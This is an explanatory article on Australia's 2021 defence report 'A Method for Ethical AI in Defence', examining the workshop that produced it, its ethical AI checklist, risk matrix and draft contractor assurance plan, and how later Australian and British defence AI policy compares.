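# The ethical AI checklist, risk matrix and assurance plan in Australia's "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence"

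## What did the 2021 report propose, and where did its tools come from?

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020), by Devitt, Gan and colleagues, is a technical report on how people who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) for the Australian military can look for ethical risks early and make someone answerable for each one. The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, issued it as report DSTG-TR-3786. The copyright notice is dated 2020 and the control sheet January 2021; Defence released the report publicly on 16 February 2021.

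The Method, which some later writers shorten to MEAID, has four authors from the three bodies that sponsored the work. Kate Devitt and Robert Bolia worked in the Aerospace Division of the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG). Wing Commander Michael Gan came from Plan Jericho, a Royal Australian Air Force innovation program, and Jason Scholz ran the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which the Department of Defence largely funds. They wrote for Defence staff and the companies that develop systems for them; a DSTG brochure addresses the tools to "AI project managers and teams". They started from the dilemma that a military may end up at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too slowly, but may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI before doing enough research.

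The Method contains three tools:

- The Ethical AI for Defence Checklist sets out six things that a project team should describe or do, from the military context of the system to the way the team will test it.
- The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table in which the team records each ethical issue, the action it will take, the person responsible and the progress so far.
- The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) is a document in which a contractor on a larger or riskier program explains how its AI software will meet the legal and ethical requirements of the Commonwealth, meaning the Australian Government as buyer.

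The Method includes a draft data item description for the LEAPP. A data item description is a contract document that sets the content, format and intended use of something a contractor must deliver, according to *DIDs*, a training page from the US Defense Acquisition University (DAU). Australian contract templates contain many of these descriptions. For example, the Australian Department of Defence's *ASDEFCON (Complex Materiel) Volume 1* (2024) has one for a final inspection and test plan, in the same numbered layout as the LEAPP draft.

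The plan would also supply material for Article 36 reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in a case study with the same main title, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, observed that these reviews typically come late in an acquisition, when the design is hard to change. They saw the Method as a way for Defence and industry to start talking sooner.

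### The Canberra workshop

Plan Jericho began developing the idea of an AI ethics workshop in 2018, and in early 2019 the three sponsors agreed to run one together. It took place in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the armed services, Defence Legal, the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many universities. Gan organised the Defence participants, and Devitt organised the academic and scientific ones.

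An attendee who described the three-day event in The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019) found a real range of opinion, including some scepticism about whether AI was worth having. The attendee noted who the sponsors were and was not surprised that the general mood was "significant but manageable". The organisers wanted a practical method for AI projects and chose attendees to suit that aim. Whether Defence should pursue such projects at all was not the main topic.

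Participants sat in small groups at eight tables, one for each context in which the military might use AI. Three contexts concerned fighting or understanding the battlefield: force application, force protection and situational understanding. A fourth, force sustainment, covered the supply and support of troops in the field. Personnel, enterprise logistics and business process improvement brought in the office side of Defence, and the last table took whatever was left. The organisers chose this spread so that autonomous weapons would not crowd out everything else. They gave no definition of AI. They also left out command, one of the armed forces' standard warfighting functions, because it overlapped with all the others, although they acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command most of all. (Command came back later, as a topic under the heading of responsibility.)

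Each working session opened with a short briefing on military decision-making, human factors or existing civilian AI principles. Participants at each table then had to think of decisions that a human and an AI system might make together, identify an ethical problem in them, search the internet for evidence and post a hypothesis on an online platform. The hypothesis had to be a simple proposition that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers gave the example that dogs should be the only companion animals in the cabin on domestic flights. They encouraged participants to post claims they doubted or even did not believe.

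In addition to participants' ideas, the platform included hypotheses that workshop leaders had posted beforehand to start discussion, and others that organisers had adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from the engineering body IEEE. The platform stayed open until 31 August. Participants earned points for the quality and quantity of their evidence and for rating other people's, and the highest scorer won a prize.

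### How 84 hypotheses became 20 topics

Of the 104 attendees, 56 used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of supporting or refuting evidence, rated the quality of one another's evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. Devitt and colleagues called the data "patchy (as expected)". The evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia articles.

To become the basis of a topic, a hypothesis had to clear four thresholds:

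- a weight of evidence above 7
- a degree of belief above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors

The last two requirements are counts, and they were not trivial to meet. The average hypothesis received between eleven and twelve votes and fewer than three pieces of evidence, which put it close to both thresholds.

The first two need some explanation, which Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*, provided. Degree of belief runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on votes. The platform treats each vote as a yes-or-no observation and uses a beta distribution, a standard statistical tool for estimating a proportion, so that confidence in the score grows as votes come in. Sample output in the paper fits the simplest form of such a model:

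degree of belief = (votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Five votes in favour and none against give 6/7, or about 0.86, which the sample shows as 0.9. If the workshop's scores followed the same formula, a hypothesis with twelve votes needed at least eleven in favour to score above 0.8.

Weight of evidence combines the number of items with the star ratings users gave them, and has no upper limit. Refuting evidence offsets supporting evidence, so a hypothesis with good arguments on both sides ends up near zero. The statistical method behind the score was not public in 2021, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding a score of 7 is. Decision-makers can use sliders on the platform to adjust both thresholds to suit the stakes. No theory fixes the number at 7, and the Method gives no reason for the settings the organisers chose.

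The filter therefore selected for agreement, since a hypothesis passed if participants liked it and few of them found much against it. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but a list of ethical concerns compiled this way may leave out questions on which informed people disagree, and a project team might most need warning about those. Devitt and her co-authors set the remaining hypotheses aside for further study and recommended more workshops.

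The workshop's platform, BetterBeliefs, grew out of Devitt's doctoral work in philosophy. She had led its development with colleagues at Queensland University of Technology, which owned the intellectual property. On 28 June 2019, a month before the workshop, BetterBeliefs Pty Ltd obtained a licence to use it, and Devitt was the company's chief executive. She declared all this in an appendix to the Method. According to her declaration, the workshop used the platform on a free trial, DSTG's commercialisation director approved its use, participants knew of her interest, and she undertook to stay out of any commercial discussion about the product while on DSTG duty. The declaration addresses her financial interest fairly thoroughly, but Devitt was also the lead author of the findings and had designed the tool that sorted them, using a scoring method that others could not inspect.

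After the workshop, the organisers consulted DSTG, the Australian Defence Force and the research centre, and compared the results with existing frameworks for ethical AI. They used the scores, the consultations and this comparison to produce 20 topics, which they grouped under five "facets", each with a question.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | command; education |
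| Governance | How is AI controlled? | confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | de-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | accountability; explainability |

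Some topics are specific enough to give an engineer something to work on. Under "confidence", participants asked whether a system that advises a commander should report its confidence level, and whether that figure should also reflect the chance that the object in view is of a kind the system never learned to recognise. "Protected symbols and surrender" covers the idea that AI could spot a red cross or red crescent and so prevent a mistaken strike on a hospital. The discussion includes the risk that an enemy could exploit this by painting a red cross on something that is not a hospital. Other topics, such as "safety", are so broad that they apply to almost any machine.

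Law is the most distinctly military facet. "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" compares its facets with the Australian Government's civilian AI principles, those of the IEEE and those of the US Department of Defense, and finds no equivalent for law in any of them. Responsibility, governance and traceability closely match the US department's principles that AI should be responsible, governable and traceable.

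### Why questions and not principles

By 2019, many ethical principles for AI already existed. Workshop participants complained that these differed in kind and justification and could contradict one another. The Strategist's writer similarly concluded that listing values such as privacy, safety and dignity is fairly easy, but applying them in a particular tool is much harder because their order of priority changes with the circumstances.

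In the Method's example of transparency, operators tend to perform better when they can see what an autonomous system is doing and why, but too much explanation overloads them and slows their decisions. A principle that systems must be transparent does not tell a designer how much explanation is too much. The Method therefore offers questions to ask, topics to consider and methods to try instead of a single set of principles for Defence.

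A critic can hold a project to a principle, even a vague one. A question such as "How can AI be trusted?" is harder to use this way because it has no wrong answer, and a team can respond to it at length without meeting any standard. Much depends on whether the tools require specific answers and on who reads them.

### What standing the report had

Participants agreed, during the workshop and afterwards, that AI projects needed a practical method for managing ethical risk, but the organisers developed the checklist, the matrix and the LEAPP themselves. Part of the material came from work already under way on Athena AI, a targeting-support system. The votes and evidence scores therefore lend support to the list of topics, but not directly to the tools.

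When the report was published, the tools were still "under internal review", so iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*, a press report from that week, said only that Defence projects "could soon be subject to" the checklist. The draft data item description is marked as not being an official Defence document, and Defence and industry were still to comment on it before anyone considered it for contracts.

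The Method's cover describes it as a report on the outcomes of a workshop only, and not an official position of Defence. In its announcement, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy and doctrine. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then Head of Air Force Capability, encouraged use of the tools, saying that applying them to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft, would help Defence explore autonomy and AI, but this was not an instruction to use them.

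Taddeo and colleagues (2024), in an article on putting AI ethics principles into practice in defence, cite the Method as evidence that Australia's defence institution has issued such principles, alongside those of Britain, the United States and NATO. The institution did not issue principles in this document, but the mistake is understandable because the Method's table of facets is headed "Ethical Principles and Topics". *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2021), a chapter Devitt herself wrote with Damian Copeland, states that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for its defence organisation, and describes the Method as a DSTG technical report.

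The Australian Department of Defence now has an official policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). It is built around five principles, which require among other things that AI be explainable, reliable and secure. Its list of related documents does not include the Method.

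## How do the checklist and the risk matrix work?

The Ethical AI for Defence Checklist takes up less than a page. Devitt and colleagues gave it six items, lettered A to F:

- A: describe the military context in which people will use the AI.
- B: explain the types of decisions that the AI supports.
- C: explain how the AI works with its human operators so that they are effective and decide ethically, and what countermeasures protect it against misuse.
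- D: explain which framework or frameworks the project will use.
- E: employ subject matter experts to guide development.
- F: employ appropriate verification and validation techniques, which check that the system matches its specification and does what its users need.

Items A to D require descriptions, while E and F require action. None of them has a pass mark, so a team can satisfy item A by accurately describing its system, even if the system is dangerous.

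Each item has a footnote that refers to supporting material. The footnote for item A refers to an appendix on the eight contexts from the Canberra workshop, with possible uses of AI in each. Force protection, for instance, includes autonomous decoys and medical evacuation, and personnel includes recruitment and promotion. The organisers warned against treating the eight as a universal classification, and the contexts can overlap. Predictive maintenance comes under enterprise logistics, which covers permanent bases and depots, but algorithms for repairing equipment in the field come under force sustainment. A team whose software does both should probably describe both, since a missed fault matters more when the vehicle is far from a workshop.

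Item B comes with a taxonomy of decision problems by Tristan Perez, a specialist in the assurance of autonomous systems. A single decision-maker may decide once, as when choosing to use a weapon against a hostile target, or many times in sequence, as when managing supplies over several months. Several decision-makers may be in conflict, like two aircraft in a chase, or may need to agree, like a jury. The taxonomy sorts decisions by their structure, so guiding a missile to a fixed target is in the same category as running a supply chain, because both are sequences. This can help a team find points where a person could step in, but it doesn't show how much harm a bad decision would do.

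Item C is the most demanding of the six. Its footnote is less precise than the others because it refers the team to all the topics under governance and trust, which make up 14 of the 20. The team must work out which of them are relevant to an operator who accepts recommendations too readily, and which to an enemy who tampers with the data.

For examples of frameworks, item D points to the Method's comparison of its facets with existing principles and two reviews of such principles. Elsewhere in the Method, Devitt and her co-authors also used "framework" for moral theories. They wrote that a project on machine ethics, in which a system makes its own moral judgements, should specify whether it relies on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics or something else. A team could therefore answer item D with a list of government principles or a theory of right and wrong, which would help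 an engineer in very different ways.

The experts in item E might come from military ethics, decision science, law, human factors or data science, and the team may hire them as consultants, contractors or staff. They would be involved early, helping conceive and plan the project, but the item gives them no power to stop it. The advice for item F is to seek out best practice in testing autonomous systems to "accelerate certification and assurance". The footnote does not name a particular test or a result that a system must achieve.

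### The eight columns of the matrix

The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is more specific than the checklist. Each row describes one activity in eight columns. The Method includes instructions for every column and one completed row, about unjust bias.

| Column | What the team enters | The completed row |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The activity it is undertaking | "AI project activity" |
| Ethical issue | The issue that the activity addresses, with its facet and topic | Identify and mitigate unjust biases in the algorithm |
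| Risks | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
| Actions | The specific steps it will take | Evaluate bias and carry out de-biasing |
| Timeline | When it will take them | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | The result of the action and the activity | Less risk to the project, for example through more stakeholder buy-in |
| Assignee | Whoever is responsible | "Stakeholder #1" |
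| Status | Progress so far | 50% complete |

The row is rather sparse for a model answer. It names neither a facet nor a topic, although the instructions call for both, and it leaves out whom the bias would harm. "50% complete" measures how much of the work someone has done, not how much of the bias they have removed. The most concrete help is a link to open-source code on explainability and bias.

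The name "risk matrix" is also a little misleading, because a risk matrix is usually a grid. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, written for Australian Government agencies, has one. Users choose one of five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and one of five levels of consequence, from insignificant to severe. The cell where they meet gives a rating of low, medium or high. For example, a "possible" event with "major" consequences rates high, and a "rare" event with "severe" consequences rates medium.

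The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a risk register without such axes. It is a running list of problems, with an owner and a state of progress for each. Roberson and colleagues report that the developers of Athena AI, the targeting-support system, returned to the list at every milestone to see which risks they had reduced, which ones a design choice had removed and which still needed monitoring.

This register has no rating scale. It can do without a grid, but its ratings need an agreed meaning. Devitt and colleagues did not define "High", and the DSTG brochure repeats the instruction to estimate risk without adding any levels. Two teams could write "high" about very different problems, and a manager would have no way to compare them. The missing scale also matters outside the matrix, because a contractor would have to produce a LEAPP only if the ethical risk were above a certain threshold. Gaetjens,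 Devitt and Shanahan (2022) later suggested in *Case Study* that each topic be rated from 1 to 3.

In the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, risk ratings affect how much of the assessment a team must complete. If the team rates every inherent risk as low, it can ask an approving officer to end the assessment after four sections. If it rates any risk as medium or high, it must complete eight more. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start these assessments for the uses of AI that government policy covers. Under the tool, one officer does the assessment and an officer with appropriate authority approves its risk ratings. The Defence matrix has a column for the person who does the work but none for an approver.

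### An invented example: faults in army vehicles

In the third column, a team estimates the risk "to the project objectives". This rating can be very different from a rating of the harm to people.

Suppose a company builds a model that predicts faults in army vehicles, so that mechanics can repair them before they cause a breakdown. The company trained it mostly on records from southern bases. In tests the model catches 92 of every 100 real faults at southern bases, but only 70 of every 100 at northern ones, where vehicles work in more heat and dust. The contract requires it to catch 85 of every 100 across the whole fleet, and nine in ten faults occur in the south. The overall result is then:

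0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.8

The model meets its target comfortably. It would go on meeting it until northern bases accounted for almost a third of all faults. The team might fill in its row like this:

| Column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Activities | Train and test the fault-prediction model |
| Ethical issue | Crews at northern bases face more undetected faults (facet: trust; topic: safety) |
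| Risks | Low |
| Actions | Collect northern repair records and retrain the model; keep up routine inspections in the north until it improves |
| Timeline | Inspections now, retraining by the end of the second quarter |
| Outcome | The model catches at least 90 of every 100 faults in each region |
| Assignee | The project's maintenance data lead |
| Status | Records in from two of four northern bases |

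"Low" is a fair answer to the question in the instructions, because the project would meet its objective even if the team took no action. But the model misses 30 of every 100 faults in the northern crews' vehicles, compared with 8 of every 100 in the south, and some of those northern faults will be in brakes or steering. If the team used the civilian grid and counted injury to crews as the consequence, it might well judge a serious accident "possible" and "major", which would give a rating of high.

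A project manager could reasonably argue that the rating should allow for the damage an accident would do to the project, perhaps by leading to an inquiry. But the crews' safety would then count only to the extent that an accident was likely to cause trouble for the project.

A better remedy is to write the ethical aim into the objectives. Roberson and colleagues report that the Athena AI project did this by making "improved ethical decision making" one of its core technical performance indicators. In the vehicle example, the contract could require 85 out of 100 at every base. The northern result would then count as a project failure, and the same instruction would produce a high rating.

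### Who answers for a risk?

Devitt and colleagues intended the tools to make sure that a project considers its ethical risks, assigns someone to each, and holds people accountable for decisions about how to treat them. They reasoned that developers already have to document technical risks, and that documenting ethical risks in a similar way would make them consider those risks early in design and keep doing so through testing.

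The matrix serves the first two aims fairly well. In the vehicle example, the team has noticed the northern problem and someone has the job of fixing it, which might not have happened if the team had looked only at the fleet-wide figure.

The matrix covers accountability only in part. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, an article from research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, treat it as an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and justify it. This requires a person who answers, an authority to answer to, a standard to judge by and some consequence. A careful team can put a standard in the outcome column, as in the invented row. But the matrix has no place for the authority or the consequence, so the maintenance data lead could leave the status unchanged for a year and no one would have a duty to ask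 why.

Zoe Stanley-Lockman, a defence analyst, took a more favourable view in 2021. In passages that Devitt and Copeland quote in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, she described the tools as procedural complements to technical verification and validation. She argued that contractors had their own reason to follow through, since an ethical or legal risk discovered late could delay development or compromise the acquisition. This is plausible where a later check, such as a legal review of a weapon, might be strict enough to catch the problem, but less so for a maintenance model that no one would send to such a review. Stanley-Lockman also called the tools "calibrated to the level of ethical risk", which is hard to reconcile with a matrix that has no scale.

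### Practical help or paperwork?

Much of the case for tools like these comes from disappointment with principles alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineering students and professional developers who had read a code of ethics gave much the same survey answers as those who had not. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". There is also demand for more practical help. According to a survey figure in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), 78% of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues.

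Principles still have some use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Some of these studies found that the Australian Government's principles had made Australian practitioners more aware of matters such as fairness and accountability. The review also found that practitioners were often aware of such matters but lacked the training to act on them, a gap that a checklist or matrix could help to fill.

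The usual objection to checklists is that people complete the form and think they have dealt with the problem. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) finds this box-ticking logic in many ethics toolkits. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) repeats earlier researchers' advice that toolkits should structure ethical deliberation while showing how complex it is. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a training course that still uses a checklist, but only to help engineers who do not know where to begin. The engineers then discuss which issues are serious and which can wait, because no team has time to treat every concern in equal depth.

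The Defence checklist is a reasonably good starting point. It requires a team to write down what the system is for and who makes the decisions, and an outsider could use those answers to ask better questions. The matrix provides some protection against empty compliance because it requires an action, a date and a name. Deng and colleagues found that companies are often unclear about who owns such documentation and struggle to keep it up to date when models change quickly. The assignee column addresses ownership, at least on paper, but someone still has to review the rows to keep them current.

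Blanchard and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the Method does not show how to derive ethical requirements from the facets. In the vehicle example, a team could start from the question "How can AI be trusted?" and decide that the model must catch 90 of every 100 faults in each region. It could equally settle on 75, or on the fleet-wide average. The Method gives no procedure for making this choice, which determines whether the northern crews have a problem that the project must solve. Blanchard and colleagues add that the Method does not specify the wider process that would make its results repeatable, and that its guidance is not specific enough for accountable decision-makers. They also warn that without an organisational culture of taking ethics seriously, this kind of work can become a tick-box exercise that justifies decisions people have already made.

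There is little evidence on whether such tools improve the systems people build. Deng and colleagues report that companies have steadily adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but only two of the 161 studies they reviewed ran controlled experiments. Most (106) used interviews, so researchers know much more about what practitioners say about these tools than about the tools' effects.

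## What is the LEAPP, and must any contractor write one?

The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) is for the customer, while a project team can keep its checklist and risk matrix internal. A contractor would have to write and deliver a LEAPP only if its contract included it. Neither Defence's current AI policy nor its standard contract template for major equipment calls for one.

Devitt and colleagues drafted the data item description for the plan, DID-ENG-SW-LEAPP, as a three-page appendix. The draft applies to software "categorised as Artificial Intelligence", but it does not define AI or specify who categorises the software. It covers AI that a contractor builds or buys from other companies.

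The Commonwealth would use the plan to see the contractor's technical planning, assess progress and risk, and inform its own planning. Official descriptions of other plans can include more uses. The set that begins with the Australian Department of Defence's *Configuration Status Accounting Report* includes a description of a configuration management plan, which explains how a contractor keeps track of versions of its hardware, software and data. The Commonwealth uses that plan partly to gain assurance that the contractor's work will meet the contract. The LEAPP draft does not list this use, even though its title includes the word "assurance".

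Where the contract requires them, four other plans rank above the LEAPP:

- the Software Management Plan
- the Integrated Support Plan, which deals with keeping the system running in service
- the Configuration Management Plan
- the Verification and Validation Plan

Engineers already work from these plans, so this ranking would put ethical tests in the same schedule as the other tests and make them harder to forget. But if the LEAPP required a further test and the software plan left no time for it, the software plan would presumably take precedence.

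### From the checklist to the plan

The first five content clauses, 6.2.1 to 6.2.5, cover the same ground as the checklist, often in similar words.

| Checklist item | LEAPP clause | What changes in the LEAPP |
|---|---|---|
| A: military context | 6.2.1.1 | The contractor also describes the environments in which the software must work |
| B: types of decisions | 6.2.1.2 | The clause covers decisions that the software makes, as well as those it supports |
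| C: human operators and misuse | 6.2.2 and 6.2.3 | Decisions must be legal as well as ethical, and the countermeasures are those "within the AI software" |
| D: frameworks | 6.2.4.1 | The frameworks are "scientific and/or academic" ones |
| E: subject matter experts | 6.2.4.2 | The contractor identifies the legal and ethical experts it used |
| F: verification and validation | 6.2.5 | The contractor sets out objectives, methods and the design milestones for tests |

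Two of these changes make the LEAPP narrower than the checklist. Clause 6.2.3 does not cover measures outside the software, such as training or rules about who may log in, though these provide much of the protection against misuse. A team answering item D of the checklist could cite a government's AI principles, but these are not obviously what the LEAPP calls "scientific and/or academic".

Clause 6.2.5 is much more detailed than item F. The contractor must identify milestones for testing whether the demands on operators, their aptitude and skills, their training and the design of the equipment are compatible. These terms come from human factors engineering, and the drafters may well have adapted a plan from that field. Such tests are useful because an operator who misreads a warning can cause harm even when the software is right. But they would not reveal every ethical problem. In the invented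 example of the army vehicles, the company could show that mechanics understood every alert without comparing the model's results at northern and southern bases. It would make that comparison only if it chose to include it in its test objectives.

### What the plan adds

Clauses 6.2.6 to 6.2.10 go beyond the checklist. If the vehicle company paid another firm to label old repair records, it would explain under clause 6.2.6 how it defines, manages and monitors that firm's work, and how it brings the firm's legal and ethical documents into the project's records. This is a worthwhile addition because a labelling mistake could make the model miss faults, and the company might never learn why.

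The text of clause 6.2.7 appears to cover what the contractor expects of the Commonwealth, although its heading, "Expectations of the Contractor", sounds like a list of the contractor's duties. The vehicle company, for example, cannot improve its model without repair records from northern bases, which the Army would presumably hold. The company could use this clause to state that it needs them.

Clause 6.2.8 covers system analysis, the early work of deciding what a system must do and which jobs go to people, hardware or software. The contractor describes how that work will include legal and ethical assurance. If someone proposed letting the fault-prediction model cancel routine inspections by itself, an objection would be much easier to act on at this point than after the company had built the feature.

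The same clause contains the five facet questions, from "Who is responsible for AI?" to "How are the actions of AI recorded?". The contractor has to describe its methods for answering these questions but does not have to give the answers, so it could explain how it would work out who was responsible without naming anyone.

Under clause 6.2.9, the contractor explains how it will base the training of operators and maintainers on the legal and ethical requirements from the system analysis. Northern mechanics, for instance, would need to know that the model misses more faults in their vehicles. Under clause 6.2.10, the contractor sets out the objectives, terms of reference, members and meeting arrangements of a Legal and Ethical Assurance Working Group, but only if the contract's statement of work requires one. The draft gives the group no power to delay or stop a project, although the group's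 terms of reference could.

The draft also has two serious gaps. It does not require the contractor to list the project's ethical risks, and it does not mention the Ethical AI Risk Matrix. The contractor would be writing the plan because of a high ethical risk, yet could complete every clause without stating that risk.

The draft also lacks the requirements that the software is meant to satisfy. Official descriptions have a clause for documents that form part of the description, such as technical standards, but in the LEAPP this clause contains only a placeholder, "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI". A project office could give the contractor a standard to plan against by putting its own requirements into the contract, such as a target for every base in the vehicle example.

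### When would a contractor have to write one?

"A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" gives two conditions for the LEAPP, program size and ethical risk, but does not apply them consistently. The executive summary offers the plan for "larger programs" whose ethical risk is "above a certain threshold". The section on the plan mentions only the risk, and the closing summary mentions only "larger acquisitions". The Defence Science and Technology Group's brochure repeats the threshold phrase. None of these passages specifies how large a program or how high the risk must be.

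It matters whether a program must meet both conditions or just one. Athena AI, the targeting-support system that helps people decide whom they may attack, comes from a small-to-medium company, according to Roberson and colleagues. If only large programs needed a LEAPP, Athena AI could be exempt because of its supplier's size. If size alone were enough, a company with a large contract for sorting invoices would have to write one. Risk is the better test, but the risk matrix has no scale on which to set a threshold.

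Devitt and colleagues also did not specify who would make the assessment. A contractor that rated its own project would have a reason to rate it just below the threshold to avoid the work.

The defence analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman was more impressed. In a passage quoted in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, she described the LEAPP as "reserved for the higher-risk applications" and called the connection between risk assessment and the checking of requirements "one of the most concrete practices" that US allies had developed for AI ethics in defence. On paper, the connection is more concrete than a list of principles, but no one could have applied it as drafted, because the draft set neither the level of risk nor the requirements to check.

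In Britain, the risk rating of a military use of AI determines who can approve it. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, has staff rate each use of AI based on both impact and likelihood. The major organisations within the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks, or delegate the decision. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each major organisation has also appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

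The British system is also incomplete. The ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A guidance card for project teams, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, lists only four ratings, omitting "severe". Even so, a British project manager who rates a risk as major knows who has to approve it, while an Australian manager who wrote "high" in the matrix could not tell from the Method whether that rating required the contractor to give Defence a LEAPP.

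Australia could not simply use the British ratings to decide when a LEAPP is required, because they measure residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. The LEAPP is supposed to explain those controls, so a contractor would have to assume they worked to find out whether it had to describe them. It would be more sensible to base the requirement on the risk before any controls.

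Britain also requires some things of AI suppliers whatever the project's level of risk. Project teams must require suppliers to show they are competent to deliver a product that Defence can trust for its intended use. Someone must also document where all training and test data came from and whether it meets legal and ethical requirements. Australia could similarly ask every AI supplier a few basic questions and require a full LEAPP for the riskiest projects.

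### The link to legal reviews of weapons

The Method's main text says the LEAPP would inform Defence's planning, "including weapons reviews under Article 36", the legal reviews Australia must carry out on new weapons. The draft description mentions only "the Commonwealth's own planning". A contractor who received only the description could not tell from it that military lawyers might rely on the answers in a LEAPP.

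That contractor might well leave out what the lawyers need. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* explains that a thorough review of an autonomous weapon includes making sure that operators understand its functions, its limits and the likely consequences of using it. Operators must be reasonably confident about how the weapon will behave before they deploy it. Several LEAPP clauses could provide evidence of this, especially those on operating environments, human operators, testing and training. But a contractor thinking only of project management might report that training was on schedule, when a reviewer would want to know what operators still misunderstood afterwards.

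Reviews tend to come late, so lawyers, engineers and users cannot work through successive versions of a design together. Roberson and colleagues proposed starting reviews during early design and development, which they expected to improve legal compliance and, ultimately, humanitarian outcomes. Article 36 supports their proposal, since it already requires review from the study of a weapon onwards.

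Their argument is persuasive, particularly for AI. If developers learn during design that a targeting system cannot reliably recognise people who are surrendering, they can collect more data or limit where commanders may use the system. If the problem emerges just before delivery, Defence must choose between a costly delay and a weapon with a known legal problem. But an early review is not enough, because a model's behaviour may change when developers retrain it. The lawyers would then have to review the system again, and a LEAPP would help them only if the contractor kept it up to date. The draft includes no schedule for updates.

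The Australian Department of Defence now has a similar rule on timing. Its March 2026 policy settings require personnel to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. The advice determines whether a review is necessary and at which stages. This addresses much of the concern about late reviews, but the duty falls on Defence's own staff. They would still need a way to get the technical facts from the contractor, which the LEAPP was meant to provide.

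### Did Defence adopt the plan?

The LEAPP was an unapproved draft when the Method was published. Devitt and Copeland described Australia's approach in November 2021, when the country had still not adopted a framework to replace the "XXXX". They reported that industry had adopted the Method and gave Athena AI as their example, but neither of the two published case studies includes a LEAPP.

By 2022 Roberson and colleagues, including two of the Method's authors, thought that responsible innovation in defence would "require mandates for ethical design and assurance of technology". They suggested building these mandates into acquisition and testing. They were acknowledging fairly clearly that offering companies useful tools would not be enough.

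The policy settings of March 2026 are a mandate of a kind. They apply to AI for Defence's use from research to decommissioning, and they have three requirements. The use of AI must be lawful, it must follow five principles, and Defence must control its risks in proportion to the possible consequences. The five principles require that:

- people take responsibility for AI and its outcomes
- designers make it possible to detect and reduce unintended bias and harm
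- people can trace how inputs lead to outputs
- Defence considers the effects on humans
- the technology is reliable and secure

Some of this resembles the facets of the Method, particularly responsibility and traceability, but that is weak evidence of influence because civilian principles contain many of the same ideas. The Department says its principles are informed by the Australian Government's 2019 AI ethics framework and its 2024 policy on responsible AI. It does not mention any of the three tools.

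The settings require stronger accountability than the Method does. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable Defence official who answers for it at its current stage. When the capability moves from acquisition into service, for example, a new officer takes over and someone must document the transfer. The officer must also record and accept the technology's risks, limits and controls, and explain them to a successor. The Method's risk matrix has only an "assignee", who might be a junior engineer at the contractor.

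But the settings place no duties directly on contractors. An Accountable Officer who buys an AI system must document its limits, and the company that built it will usually know most about them. The officer could ask for this information in the contract, and the LEAPP draft would be a reasonable starting point. The settings contain no instruction to use it or any other standard document.

If Defence had made the LEAPP a routine requirement, it would probably appear in ASDEFCON, the department's suite of contract templates. The Australian Department of Defence's *Change Log ASDEFCON (Strategic Materiel) Version 5.4* (2026) lists both the changed and unchanged data item descriptions in the template for major equipment. The only items under the code DID-ENG-SW, which the LEAPP draft also uses, are a software list and a Software Management Plan. The department substantially edited the latter,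 but the log does not link the edits to AI.

Other recent revisions do not appear to fill the gap. The Australian Department of Defence's *Change Log ASDEFCON (Strategic Materiel) Version 5.3* (2024) records changes to the provisions on ethical behaviour and a new clause on a supplier code of conduct, but its summary does not mention AI. The summary in the department's *Table of changes version 3.1 to version 3.2* (2026), which covers a template for shorter support contracts, includes new safety and security requirements but nothing on AI.

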